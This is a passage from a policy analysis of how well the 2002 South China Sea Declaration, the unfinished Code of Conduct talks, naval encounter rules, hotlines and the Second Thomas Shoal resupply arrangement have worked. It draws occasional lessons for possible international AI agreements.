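Beckman concludes that all the parties have complied with this clause. When China signed, it held seven features in the Spratlys, the newest being Mischief Reef, and all its artificial islands there stand on those seven. Vietnam has also built on features it already held. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a Washington project that tracks the region by satellite, reports in *Occupation and Island Building* that five claimants occupy nearly 70 reefs and islets across the whole sea and have built more than 90 outposts.

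The clause against settling uninhabited islands and reefs is narrow, but it has a starting date, and a breach leaves visible traces. A garrison needs buildings, supply boats and usually a flag, which commercial satellites can photograph without anyone's permission, and the injured state has a strong reason to publish the pictures. A promise not to train AI models above a certain size could be just as exact, but photographs would be much less likely to reveal a breach.

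The main challenge to Beckman's verdict came in December 2022. The Japan Times (2022) carried a report in which officials presented images of what they said was Chinese construction at four unoccupied Spratly features. They said fishing fleets under Beijing's control had done the work over the previous decade, and called it the first known case of a state building on territory it did not already occupy. BNN Bloomberg's *China accused of building on unoccupied reefs in South China Sea* reported the allegation alongside the Declaration's wording on uninhabited features.

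If the allegation is true, China has come close to breaking the promise but has not clearly broken it. The parties promised not to inhabit empty features, and nobody has shown that people moved onto these four. The phrase "erection of structures" would have settled the matter, but China had asked ASEAN to remove it.

### Self-restraint and the artificial islands

The parties never said which activities would "complicate or escalate" a dispute, so each could judge its own conduct. China began large-scale land reclamation in the Spratlys in September 2013, dredging sand and coral from the seabed and piling it onto reefs. AMTI's *Vietnam Ramps Up Spratly Island Dredging* reports that China created more than 3,200 acres of land, about 13 square kilometres, between 2013 and 2016. China built harbours, runways and military facilities on it.

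Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who had signed the Declaration, said that China had stopped reclaiming land by June 2015. AMTI (2017) published evidence that work had continued in the Paracels, at Tree Island and North Island. It is unclear whether the Declaration applies there, because the parties did not define the area it covers.

Vietnam created only about 120 acres of land in the decade to 2022, but it has built much faster under a programme that began in 2021. AMTI's *Scaling Up* put Vietnam's total at 2,236 acres in March 2025, compared with more than 3,500 for China in the Spratlys. A year later, AMTI's *Keeping Score* put Vietnam's total at about 2,771 acres. Pollock and Symon (2026), in *Could Vietnam’s new South China Sea bases open a ‘Pandora’s box’*, found that the work had spread to all 21 reefs and other features that Vietnam holds in the Spratlys. China has also resumed dredging,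 and new work at Antelope Reef in the Paracels has raised its total to about 5,460 acres, according to Baird Maritime's *Vietnam adds hundreds of acres in South China Sea island-building*. That figure covers more of the sea than Vietnam's, so the two are not strictly comparable.

Many analysts consider China's land reclamation a violation of the Declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Land Reclamation in the South China Sea*. Building military bases on disputed reefs is a fair example of an activity that escalates a dispute. But Beckman points out that international law does not forbid a state to reclaim land or build military facilities on islands it occupies, if it respects its duties to the marine environment. China can also argue that ASEAN considered a ban on structures and agreed to leave it out of the Declaration.

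Neither China nor Vietnam showed restraint in the ordinary sense of the word. Vietnam's case is more informative because it had demanded the ban on new structures and then became the second-largest builder. With no agreed limit, Vietnam would have gained little by holding back while China's bases grew. The deletion of the ban in 2002 was a better predictor of conduct after 2013 than the commitment to self-restraint that stayed in the text.

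### Scarborough Shoal

Scarborough Shoal is a ring of reef and rocks in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, far from the Spratlys. Chinese maritime law enforcement ships took control of it in 2012, and China has held it since. *Manila's push for a new rulebook in the South China Sea* (Grossman, 2026), an analysis for the International Crisis Group, describes how Chinese ships have driven Filipino fishermen from their traditional grounds and pushed Philippine government vessels roughly 40 nautical miles away.

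The pressure has grown quickly. Sato (2026), in *Occupational Risk?*, measured it for AMTI in ship-days, counting one for each day a Chinese coast guard vessel was present there. The total was 516 in 2024 (an average of between one and two ships a day), 1,099 in 2025 (three a day) and 933 in the first half of 2026 (more than five a day). The data come from the ships' own tracking signals, so they omit any vessel that switched off its transmitter.

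In June 2026 China towed a floating platform to Scarborough Shoal, then removed it after Philippine protests. The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* described the episode as part of a long history of Chinese expansion in Philippine waters that has often begun with small objects such as buoys. On 30 October the Chinese military ran combat readiness patrols around the shoal and called them a "necessary countermeasure" to Philippine actions, according to AsiaOne's *China conducts combat readiness patrols around disputed shoal in South China Sea* (2026).

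China has therefore gained most of what an occupation would bring without stationing anyone on the rocks. Grossman sees a similar situation at Sabina Shoal, closer to the Philippine mainland, where the concentration of Chinese ships keeps most Philippine vessels out and resembles a "de facto occupation". The promise about uninhabited features only concerns people living on them, so a state can keep it and still take control of the surrounding water. Only the vague clause on self-restraint applies to taking control in this way, and China presents its patrols as a response to provocation.

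The promise of peaceful settlement has a mixed record. Since 2002, no claimant has fought a battle like those of 1974 and 1988 over a feature. But Chinese crews have used water cannon and military-grade lasers against Philippine vessels and rammed them, in one case wounding a Philippine sailor. These actions are hard to reconcile with a promise to avoid "the threat or use of force".

### Who broke the Declaration, and whether it binds anyone

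China says the Philippines broke the Declaration. In January 2013, the year after it lost access to Scarborough Shoal, the Philippines brought a case against China under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows one party to take another to compulsory arbitration over many kinds of dispute. China refused to take part. It argued that the Declaration and several joint statements together formed an agreement to settle disputes only by negotiation, and that the Philippines had breached its obligation under international law by going to arbitration.

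If the tribunal had accepted this, it might have lost the power to hear the case, since the Convention lets states agree on another way of settling a dispute. Tran had already written in 2011 that the negotiation clause would help China keep ASEAN states from going to arbitration.

The tribunal ruled unanimously on jurisdiction on 29 October 2015. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Renders Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015) summarises the tribunal's finding that the Declaration is a political agreement that the parties did not intend to be legally binding. The Declaration provides no mechanism for binding settlement and does not exclude other means of settling disputes, so it did not prevent the Philippines from bringing its case.

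China rejected the ruling the next day. Its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2015) called the ruling "null and void" and accused the Philippines of damaging mutual trust by breaching a consensus to negotiate. Beijing said in another official statement, carried by China Daily (2017), that Manila had "violated its own solemn commitment" in the Declaration.

China's position is awkward because its negotiators had preferred a text without legal force, and its lawyers then cited that text as a legal barrier to arbitration. In the paragraph they relied on, the parties also promise to settle disputes in accordance with the Convention, which provides for arbitration. China's argument is more reasonable as a political complaint, because the paragraph does refer to negotiations between the states directly concerned. The Philippines could answer that it had tried to negotiate and that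 China had already taken the shoal.

The ruling means that no party can sue another for breaking the Declaration. That freed the Philippines to go to arbitration, and it also protects China and Vietnam from legal claims under the Declaration over their artificial islands. None of the parties has renounced the Declaration. On 25 July 2016, less than two weeks after the tribunal's final award found no legal basis for China's broadest claims, the foreign ministers of ASEAN and China jointly called it a "milestone document" (ASEAN, 2016).

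### How much to credit to the text

The promise about uninhabited features is the only one with a good record, but its depth, as Downs and colleagues use the word, depends on what the claimants would have done without it. China took its last Spratly reef in 1995, seven years before it signed, so the Declaration did not interrupt a run of Chinese seizures. The earlier bilateral code with the Philippines, the reaction to Mischief Reef or a wish for better relations may already have been enough to stop further seizures.

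Another explanation is that the claimants had already taken the features worth having. This is somewhat plausible for small islands with dry land, but much less so for reefs. China dredged Mischief Reef into an air and naval base, and could presumably have done the same at Scarborough Shoal, which it has controlled for fourteen years.

The risk of a crisis with the United States is a stronger explanation than the Declaration for why China has not built on Scarborough Shoal. The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, and adding land to a reef China already held did not carry the same risk. Patrol ships are also easier to withdraw than a garrison. A cautious Chinese government might have behaved in much the same way without the Declaration.

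The text still deserves some credit, for two reasons. First, China had left a ban on new occupation out of its own draft and accepted one only after the Philippines threatened to walk out, which suggests that the clause did more than describe what everyone already intended. Second, all the parties have shown restraint. Since 2021 Vietnam has had the dredgers, money and motive to expand, and it has built on every Spratly feature it holds but, according to Beckman, has not occupied a new one. This is not proof, because expanding an existing base is cheaper and safer than starting another. But each claimant knows that a new occupation would be visible within days and would give its rivals an excuse to do the same. The Declaration did not create that fear, but it gave the claimants a shared definition of new occupation and a shared date from which to count it.

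Beckman thinks the clause could still be useful. The Philippines has kept troops at Second Thomas Shoal since 1999 on a navy ship that it deliberately ran aground there. He suggests that China could formally pledge, under the Declaration, not to occupy the shoal if the Philippines withdrew its troops. Manila would then be relying on a non-binding promise. The promise has a good record of being kept when it comes to inhabiting reefs, but Manila would have nothing to stop Chinese ships from surrounding the shoal as they have surrounded Scarborough.

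## The South China Sea Code of Conduct, unfinished after two decades

ASEAN and China treated the Declaration as a first step. In it they promised to work towards a code of conduct, a fuller set of rules for behaviour in the South China Sea, and in November 2026 they missed their latest deadline for finishing it. They have not adopted a text, so the evidence comes from the negotiations rather than from compliance. They reached agreement in 2002 by leaving out the hard questions, which they have been trying to answer since.

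### What each starting date marks

Writers date the start of the talks to 2002, 2005, 2013 or 2018, depending on what they count. In 2002 the parties agreed only on the goal and set no deadline. They stated that adopting a code "would further promote peace and stability in the region" (quoted by ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, 2017).

The Associated Press dates the negotiations from 2005 in *China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact* (ABC News, 2026). But according to AMTI's *Blueprint for South China Sea Code of Conduct*, the document officials drafted that year was a set of guidelines for carrying out the Declaration, and they did not adopt them until 2011. Official consultations on the Code itself began in Suzhou in September 2013 (Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs, *ASEAN and China launch official consultations on code of conduct*, 2013). The parties had no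 common draft until 2018, and Chatham House's *With the Philippines as ASEAN chair* (2025) dates formal negotiations from that year.

It is fairest to measure how long such an agreement takes from 2013, because officials spent the earlier years on the Declaration, and starting from 2018 would leave out the five years they needed to produce a draft. By that measure, the Code has taken thirteen years so far, compared with less than three for the common text of the Declaration. An AI agreement that moved at the same speed from 2027 would still be unfinished in 2040, though few AI issues involve territory so directly.

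The consultations produced little until late 2016, when they gained momentum a few months after the tribunal ruled against China. ASEAN and China announced a draft framework in May 2017 and adopted it that August. The framework only listed the issues that the Code would address, according to FPRI's *Uncertain Prospects* (2020). In June 2018, officials agreed on a single draft in Changsha, China. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, presented it that August as a "living document", according to The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN, China debuts COC single draft* (2018). All the governments would work from this draft, but the copy that the news agency AFP obtained still set out their separate bargaining positions, as Philstar's *Beijing wants South China Sea drills with ASEAN, excluding US* (2018) reported.

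Negotiators then went through the draft in passes that diplomats call readings, accepting some wording and putting brackets around the rest. They finished a first reading in 2019 and a second in 2023. They lost much of the time between to the pandemic, because governments did not want to negotiate by video. In July 2023 they adopted guidelines for speeding up the talks and gave themselves three years to finish, according to the Lowy Institute (2024), an Australian think tank. By May 2025 they had reached a third reading, but Joanne Lin and Pou Sothirak, in Fulcrum's *The Elusive Code*, found the key issues still "heavily bracketed". Fulcrum's *The Code of Conduct for the South China Sea* compared following the talks to *Groundhog Day*, a film in which a man keeps reliving the same day.

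### The push to finish in 2026

The Philippines became ASEAN Chair for 2026 and made the Code its top priority. Malaysia, which coordinates ASEAN's relations with China until July 2027, led the negotiations jointly with China. *Between talks and tensions* (Yi, 2026) reports that Theresa Lazaro, the Philippine foreign secretary, called for weekly meetings to produce a text by July. The parties instead met about once a month. Lazaro later counted nine rounds of talks and two meetings of senior officials, while the Associated Press counted at least ten rounds.

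In July Grossman suggested that Manila might save face by declaring the negotiations substantively complete and sending the text into a long legal review. On 15 November, at the ASEAN summit in Manila, Lazaro announced the "substantial completion" of the negotiations, though major questions remained open. The parties had provisionally agreed on about 80 percent of the draft's paragraphs (Cepeda 2026, *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026*).

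Lazaro said negotiators had settled one of four major issues, the Code's relation to the Declaration. The Declaration will remain the foundation, and the Code will build on its principles with more effective provisions. They also agreed that the Code would provide for voluntary cooperation at sea and manage disputes without settling who owns what. They have not agreed on whether the Code will be legally binding, what area it will cover or how it will define sensitive terms.

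Lazaro estimated that the remaining work might take another five to six months, until April or May 2027. The next day she would not repeat the estimate, saying, "I don't think I can give you a timeline" (Galaura, 2026, *Chinese premier commits to early conclusion of ‘substantive, effective’ South China Sea code*). She said Premier Li Qiang had just committed China to an early conclusion consistent with the law of the sea. *Chinese premier urges China, ASEAN to stand united, overcome distractions* (2026), from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, also reports that Li hoped for an early conclusion and that he called on both sides to oppose "external interference".

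Singapore now takes over the talks. It has no claim in the South China Sea and gets on well with Beijing, so Chatham House had suggested a year earlier that it was better placed than the Philippines to finish them. But Lazaro's estimate looks optimistic given the results of 2026, when the parties held more meetings than ever and settled only one major issue. Robles reported in *Now or never?* that analysts at a 2025 maritime forum in Manila put agreement about a decade away, if it came at all.

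### Why the open points are hard

The negotiators keep the current text secret, so most of what outsiders know about the governments' positions comes from the 2018 draft, which Carl Thayer, a specialist on Vietnam and its security, analysed in detail. Some of those positions may have changed since.

**Geographic scope.** According to Thayer, Vietnam proposed that the Code apply to "all disputed features and overlapping maritime areas claimed under" the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Gregory Poling of AMTI pointed out that this would leave out waters that China claims by historic right, which the Convention does not recognise. If a Chinese coast guard ship blocked a Vietnamese survey vessel in waters where only Vietnam has a claim under the Convention, the Code would not apply on a strict reading, although Vietnam wants it to prevent this kind of confrontation. If the Code instead covered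 everything that China claims, the ASEAN states might seem to accept a claim that the tribunal rejected. Poling thought careful drafting could solve the problem if every government wanted a solution.

Vietnam and China still disagree over whether the Code should cover the Paracels, and some ASEAN members side with China. The Philippines needs the Code to cover Scarborough Shoal.

**Legal force.** Accounts differ on whether China wants a binding Code. Chatham House reported that the Philippines wanted a binding Code monitored by ASEAN-led bodies, and that China strongly opposed this. *Code of Conduct in the South China Sea* (2026), an essay for the Tokyo security institute RIPS, argues that China and the ASEAN states all want a binding text. Lin and Pou offer a way to reconcile these accounts, suggesting that China might accept a binding Code if it contained China's preferred wording, and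 otherwise prefers a flexible political document. Philippine officials disagree about whether to seek a binding text, since it could also bind Manila to terms that favour China. Lazaro noted that some ASEAN members might need to ratify a binding Code, so it could also stall at that stage.

The RIPS essay calls the argument over legal force nearly meaningless unless the parties also decide who verifies a breach and what happens afterwards. Lin and Pou report that China has resisted ASEAN's proposals for reporting and monitoring. In the 2018 draft, Indonesia and Vietnam suggested taking disagreements to the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation's High Council, a body of ministers that has never met. Its rulings would not bind anyone, and Poling objected that only ASEAN members could form it. He proposed a similar panel to which all the parties, including China, would nominate members.

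Outsiders can already see much of what happens in the South China Sea. Satellites photograph the reefs, and the Philippine coast guard publishes evidence of Chinese ships' conduct. But there is no accepted judge of whether an action breaks the rules. An agreement on how companies train or test AI models would lack both a judge and this kind of visible evidence.

In 2025 the parties still disagreed about the meaning of "disputed feature", "incident" and "self-restraint". Only Vietnam tried to define "militarisation" in the 2018 draft. Xi Jinping said in 2015 that China did not intend to pursue militarisation in the South China Sea, and China and the United States have since accused each other of it. The RIPS essay describes a hypothetical case in which an ASEAN state holds an exercise with an outside navy after the Code takes effect. China calls the exercise militarisation and sends more ships,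 the ASEAN state calls the ships militarisation, and both claim self-defence. Governments that promised to warn one another of AI incidents would also need to agree on what counts as one.

In the 2018 draft of the code, China proposed regular joint military exercises with the ASEAN states. It also proposed that exercises with countries from outside the region take place only if the parties "are notified beforehand and express no objection", which would have let China block Balikatan, the American-Philippine exercise. Hoang Thi Ha, an analyst at ISEAS, told AFP that the proposal was obviously aimed at the United States.

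China also proposed joint oil and gas exploration that would exclude companies from outside the region. The ASEAN claimants have less developed oil industries than China and need foreign technology, according to IMOA's *Beijing seeks to block outsiders from drilling in South China Sea*, so the proposal would have made China their obvious partner. Some observers suspected that China expected a refusal and wanted to prolong the talks. Grossman reported in 2026 that China had consistently sought a veto over exercises and energy contracts, which suggests that it actually wants the clauses. In an AI agreement, a comparable clause might restrict joint testing with American laboratories or contracts with American cloud companies. ASEAN members that depend on those companies would have a similar reason to refuse.

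### What 80 percent measures

The percentage counts paragraphs, which differ greatly in importance. In a hypothetical draft of fifty, forty might repeat principles from the Declaration or provide for cooperation on pollution and rescue at sea, while the other ten say where the Code applies, what it forbids and whether it is binding. Negotiators who agreed on the first forty would have finished 80 percent of the text, possibly without changing what any ship is allowed to do. If they then deleted five of the disputed paragraphs, the share would rise to 89 percent without anyone making a concession. Grossman reported that the Philippine foreign ministry was willing to cut the agreement to the bare minimum to win China's consent, so such deletions are a real possibility.

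Because of these open questions, the parties may also reopen paragraphs they count as agreed. A government may accept a promise of self-restraint while the Code is a political text, then object once the promise becomes legally binding or the government's lawyers see how the term is defined.

Published estimates of how much the parties achieved in 2026 differ. Malaysia said in January that they had agreed on 70 percent of the draft. Lazaro said in November that the negotiations had been about half complete before the Philippines took over, as Galaura (2026) reported in *No South China Sea code under PH's ASEAN chairship*. Diplomats told the Associated Press before the summit that the October round had brought the total to about 80 percent. Lazaro put it at 77 percent on 14 November and 80 percent on 15 November. If the total reached 80 percent, the year added ten points by Malaysia's figure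 and thirty by Lazaro's. Nobody outside the talks can check these numbers without the text.

The record looks weaker when measured by major issues, with one of four settled, and even that count depends on the list. The settled issue, the Code's relation to the Declaration, was not among the four Grossman listed in July: scope, legal status, enforcement and dispute settlement, and the role of outside powers and military activities. Settling it was progress, since Lin and Pou had listed it as unresolved in 2025, but the Declaration cannot supply the Code's missing area or definitions because it lacks them too. Naval analyst Collin Koh told Reuters that resolving the remaining differences would take "major concessions", according to AsiaOne's *ASEAN, China fail to conclude South China Sea code of conduct* (2026).

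### Why it has taken so long

Many critics think China has used the talks to gain time, and the dates make this plausible. The first official consultation on the Code took place in September 2013, the month China began its large-scale dredging in the Spratlys. By the time the parties adopted a framework four years later, China had built its artificial islands there. During the 2026 talks it towed its floating platform to Scarborough Shoal, and according to Yi the Philippines also reported a 352-metre barrier there. The negotiations did not stop China from improving its position, whatever it hoped to gain from them.

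That does not prove that China set out to prolong the talks. The RIPS essay describes years of foot-dragging after 2002, but also a sudden Chinese interest in the Code after the tribunal's 2016 award, which China hoped the Code would dilute. China also agreed to the 2023 deadline. Vietnam has used the time too, doing most of its island-building after 2021. A simpler explanation is that China can accept either outcome. A Code on its terms would help keep outside powers away, and the lack of one leaves its ships free to act. The essay argues that failure would damage ASEAN's reputation more than China's. If so, China has little reason to make the concessions that would end the talks.

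Koh partly blames divisions inside ASEAN, including those over the Code's geographic scope. The members disagree about what the status quo is and how far to restrict exercises with outside navies. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are more willing than most claimants to accept broad references to international law in place of the Convention. An analyst in Free Malaysia Today's *Tough to cut South China Sea deal with Beijing by 2026* (2025) said the ASEAN claimants distrust one another "as much as they distrust China".

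Events at sea have worsened some of these divisions. In the 2018 draft, Vietnam called for an end to building artificial islands and military installations. It has since become the largest builder among the ASEAN claimants, so a strict ban would now restrict Vietnam as well as China. In a negotiation this long, a country's interests can change after it makes its first proposals.

But unity within ASEAN would not be enough to produce a Code. Even if all eleven members agreed to include the Paracels, China would still refuse. Some members have settled maritime disputes to which China was not a party, as Indonesia and Vietnam did in 2022 when they agreed on the boundary between their exclusive economic zones. Division among members slows the talks and gives China openings, but it does not explain the disagreements with China over monitoring and outside powers.

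Some officials and analysts on the ASEAN side prefer delay to a weak agreement. Lazaro said in Washington in June 2026 that a bad Code would be worse than none. Aries Arugay, a visiting fellow at ISEAS, warned as the November summit opened that a weak text could constrain the Philippines and other claimants without restraining China. Lin and Pou worry that a weak Code would make the job look finished and discourage further attempts.

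China cited the Declaration's vague promise of negotiations when it tried to block the Philippine arbitration case, which is a reason to worry about a Code in similarly general language. Such a Code would also leave Chinese ships in control of the waters around Scarborough. If it were merely vague, the Philippines would be roughly where it is with no Code, but if it also gave China a say over exercises with the United States, the Philippines would be weaker. 9DASHLINE's *The South China Sea Code as a test of ASEAN’s agency* grants that even a thin Code might modestly reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

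This fear explains some of the hesitation in 2026 but little of the delay in earlier years, when there was no nearly finished text to reject. The Philippine government is also divided, as its defence department finds the foreign ministry's stripped-down version unacceptable.

Defenders of the talks argue that negotiating has value even without an agreement because it keeps officials in contact and gives each government a reason to avoid a crisis. If this effect were strong, the sea should have been calmer when the parties talked more. In 2026 they met about monthly, yet the Chinese coast guard presence at Scarborough kept growing. The dangerous confrontations at Second Thomas Shoal in 2023 and 2024 happened during the three-year drive to finish the Code. Grossman reports that fewer Chinese ships now operate around Thitu Island, where the Philippines has a small civilian settlement, but an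 expert who tracks the ships thinks China moved them to Scarborough.

Clashes at sea have also sometimes delayed the talks. Defenders of the talks can still point out that nobody has left the negotiations and that no claimant has fought a battle over a reef while they continued. Both facts are consistent with the talks restraining governments a little, but also with governments avoiding a battle for other reasons. The talks largely stopped during the pandemic, but it disrupted so much else that comparing that period with others would prove little about which explanation is right.

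## Rules for encounters at sea, hotlines and the Second Thomas Shoal arrangement

While the Code of Conduct talks dragged on, navies, foreign ministries and coast guards agreed on smaller matters, such as how warships should behave when they meet by chance and whom officials can call in a crisis. China and the Philippines also agreed on how Manila could supply its outpost at Second Thomas Shoal. None of these agreements is binding or deals with who owns the reefs. They took between five weeks and fourteen years to reach, and the parties have kept some much better than others.

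### What a warship does under the encounter code

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea is a short manual for naval ships and aircraft. Twenty-one countries adopted it in Qingdao, China, on 22 April 2014, at the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a meeting that navy chiefs hold every two years.

If a Malaysian frigate met a Chinese destroyer at night, the frigate's officer of the watch would radio the destroyer, identify the frigate and explain what it was doing. Both crews would use standard phrases to reduce the language barrier, such as "alpha", which means divers are in the water nearby (Star-Advertiser, *Asia-Pacific navies sign agreement to improve communication*). The Chinese military scholar Zhou (2014) writes in *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* that ships should keep a safe speed and distance and stay clear of vessels in formation. They should not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missiles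 or fire-control radar, which guides weapons to a target. Crews should not shine lasers that could hurt people, and pilots should not perform aerobatics near a ship.

The idea took a long time to win acceptance. Zhou traces it to a New Zealand proposal of 1994, and Le Mière (2014), in *Managing unplanned encounters at sea*, dates the symposium's discussions from 2000. In 2012 China alone rejected the text, reportedly because the word "code" sounded too much like law. Two years later it accepted a text at a meeting its own navy organised.

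Extending the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea to the South China Sea took only fourteen months. According to *The 19th China-ASEAN Summit Issues Joint Statement* (2016), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China proposed in July 2015 that officials negotiate measures to manage risks at sea until the Code of Conduct was ready, and ASEAN's members agreed. The leaders adopted a joint statement in Vientiane on 7 September 2016, eight weeks after the tribunal had ruled against China's broadest claims.

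The full text, China Daily's *Joint Statement on the Application of the Code for Unplanned Encounters* (2016), helps explain the speed. The leaders promised that their "naval ships and naval aircraft" would follow the code's safety and communication procedures when they met in the South China Sea. Nine of the eleven governments, including China's, belonged to the symposium and had already adopted the code. The other two were Myanmar and landlocked Laos. The statement added a political endorsement and a named area to what most of the navies had accepted in 2014, so the new commitment was small.

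Nobody has the job of ruling on breaches. The crews involved can usually see one, but outsiders have to rely on whatever video or radar records the navies choose to publish.

### Why coast guards and militia fall outside it

The simplest reason the code omits coast guards is that navies wrote it. A navy chief cannot give orders to a coast guard under another ministry, as China's was in 2014. By 2016 the omission was a choice, because the leaders' statement that year covered only navies even though Singapore had proposed that ASEAN and China extend the code to coast guards.

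Governments also use navies and coast guards differently. A warship in transit usually has nothing to gain from a near miss. A coast guard ship trying to keep a supply boat away from a reef has to get in its way, which it cannot do from a safe distance. Rules would be even harder to extend to the maritime militia, fishing vessels whose crews work with China's armed forces. China generally describes these crews as ordinary fishermen, so it could not easily accept naval rules for them without admitting that it directs them.

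The 1972 collision regulations, a binding treaty, apply to vessels of every kind, including coast guard ships, and all the states around the South China Sea accept them. In 2016 the tribunal found that Chinese law enforcement ships had broken these rules near Scarborough Shoal in 2012 by manoeuvring dangerously close to Philippine vessels. Because the ships broke binding rules, extending a voluntary code to them might change little.

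Officials have made little progress since. In their current plan of action, ASEAN and China promise to "encourage concerned parties to prevent incidents at sea" and say they may arrange dialogues between maritime law enforcement agencies.

### Guidelines for military aircraft

The 2014 code covers naval aircraft but not those of air forces. ASEAN's defence ministers addressed part of this gap in October 2018, when they adopted the Guidelines for Air Military Encounters in Singapore. Under these voluntary guidelines, pilots are supposed to keep a safe distance, speak clearly and courteously over the radio, and avoid reckless manoeuvres. China, the United States and the other ADMM-Plus partners supported the guidelines in principle, which is weaker than adopting them.

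The guidelines have not stopped Chinese pilots from taking risks. In August 2024 the Philippines said that Chinese aircraft had dropped flares in the path of a Philippine air force plane over Scarborough Shoal. The US Defense Department counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft across the region in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Beijing wants to discourage American surveillance flights near China's coast, and frightening their pilots helps to do that. Guidelines that depend on both pilots wanting a safe flight offer little protection against such interceptions.

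### Navies and coast guards compared

The China Power project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 45 major incidents in the South China Sea between 2010 and 2016. Chinese coast guard or other law enforcement ships took part in 71 percent of them, or 80 percent if incidents in which a Chinese naval ship was doing law enforcement work are included. A legal study, *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations*, also found that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law enforcement vessels and aircraft.

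These figures count incidents but don't show how often encounters lead to them, because nobody publishes the number of encounters that pass quietly. Coast guard ships may simply spend more time near disputed reefs. But the later record shows a similar pattern. In 2023 and 2024, the ships that rammed Philippine vessels and fired water cannon at them were mainly from the Chinese coast guard, while encounters between Chinese and Southeast Asian warships produced nothing comparable.

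Warships have not always followed the code. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer passed within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur, an American destroyer, in the Spratlys. In February 2020, according to the Philippine military, a Chinese corvette pointed its fire-control radar at a Philippine corvette, an act the code specifically discourages.

Marine Link, a shipping news site, reported in 2015 that US military officials thought the code and related agreements had helped prevent incidents as severe as the near-collision involving the cruiser USS Cowpens in December 2013 and a Chinese fighter's close pass in August 2014. But the fighter's pass happened four months after the navies adopted the code. A single quiet year was also too short to prove much, as the Decatur incident later showed.

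The code probably did not push the danger from navies to coast guards. China used law enforcement ships to take control of Scarborough Shoal in 2012, two years before the code existed, and most of the incidents between 2010 and 2016 also involved such ships. China had already found that these ships could press its claims with less risk of starting a war than navy ships, so the code covered the service that had more reason to be careful.

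One comparison does favour the code, because the Chinese navy has behaved more aggressively towards ships that are not warships. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard ship collided while chasing a Philippine coast guard vessel near Scarborough Shoal. The code did not apply because the Philippine vessel was not a naval ship. But China also wanted to keep the Philippines away from the contested shoal, and Chinese officers may have thought that harassing a coast guard vessel was less likely to start a war. The evidence doesn't show which of these explains the difference. The code has probably helped crews who wanted to avoid an accident but done little to restrain those ordered to intimidate.

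### Hotlines that reach the wrong people

At the same 2016 summit, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders approved guidelines for a hotline among senior foreign ministry officials for maritime emergencies. Defence ministers have a separate system, the ASEAN Direct Communications Infrastructure. ADMM-Plus' *Joint Statement by the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting Plus* (2025) lists it as a means of timely communication among ministers from ASEAN, China and the other partners.

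China and the Philippines agreed to set up their own hotline between their foreign ministries in January 2023, when President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. visited Beijing. If ships were about to collide, an official in Manila could call a counterpart in Beijing, who would in theory contact the agency in charge of the Chinese ships.

The line failed seven months later. On 5 August 2023 Chinese coast guard ships fired water cannon at Philippine boats taking supplies to Second Thomas Shoal, and only one of the two supply boats got through. The Philippine foreign ministry said that it had tried for several hours during the incident to reach its Chinese counterpart on the line, and that nobody had answered.

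American officials have had similar trouble. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times the US had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. Chinese officials may need clearance from above before they speak to a foreign government in a crisis, and the crisis can end before they get it. A ministry may also have reason not to answer if it knows that its own country's ships are using force on purpose, since answering only exposes it to a demand that they stop. And China's foreign ministry has little authority over the coast guard, so even a willing official might have had nothing to offer.

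When a hotline call goes unanswered, the caller knows, but others have difficulty confirming it. The public knows about the 2023 failure only because Manila announced it, and calls that prevented a clash may have gone unreported. Hotlines may therefore work somewhat better than their public record suggests.

In July 2024 China and the Philippines agreed to add channels, including one between representatives named by their leaders. They also planned a line between their coast guards, to be set up once the two agencies had concluded a new memorandum. Yi reported in mid-2026 that officials had held three rounds of talks that year on updating an existing coast guard memorandum and that she expected a modest result. The Philippine foreign ministry promptly denied a senator's claim that the updated memorandum would allow joint patrols. The coast guards therefore have the least developed line, although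 their crews are the most likely to collide. An AI incident contact point would have the same weakness if it sat in a foreign ministry with no quick way to reach the company or military unit that ran the system.

### The understanding on Second Thomas Shoal

The Philippine troops on Second Thomas Shoal (Ayungin to Filipinos, Ren'ai Jiao to China) live aboard the grounded BRP Sierra Madre, a rusting ship from the Second World War. They depend on boats for food, water and replacements, and the hull needs constant repair. China wants the ship gone, and can achieve that by stopping the boats and letting the ship decay.

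On 17 June 2024 Chinese coast guard crews with knives, sticks and an axe stopped a Philippine navy supply mission, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb, according to an AFP report in the newspaper Dawn. On 21 July the two governments announced an understanding on resupply missions. Manila gave no details but said the deal would not prejudice either side's position in the South China Sea, according to The News' *China, Philippines agree on South China Sea resupply missions*. Beckman has blamed the lack of such a clause for the weak record of cooperation under the 2002 Declaration. A week after the announcement, a civilian vessel with a Philippine coast guard escort reached the ship without a confrontation, according to DW's *Manila completes naval resupply run amid US-China friction* (2024).

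China and the Philippines have never published the text of the arrangement, and they have disagreed about its contents since the day after the announcement, when Manila denied China's statement that Manila had agreed to give prior notice and allow on-site checks. The clearest account in English of China's reading is AMTI's *Divergence and tacit understanding in the China Philippines provisional arrangement*, by Liu Xiaobo, a retired Chinese navy captain. Manila's version comes mostly from its foreign ministry, as in the Inquirer's *Ayungin deal does not require China’s approval for missions* (2026).

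| Point | China's account | The Philippines' account |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Manila reports each mission in advance, and China may refuse | Manila needs no permission |
| Inspection | China checks the mission on site | Nobody may board or inspect Philippine vessels |
| Cargo | Basic living supplies, not large amounts of building material | "Daily necessities"; only the Philippines may authorise structures on the shoal |
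| Purpose | A stopgap until Manila removes the ship | A way to avoid clashes while the ship stays |

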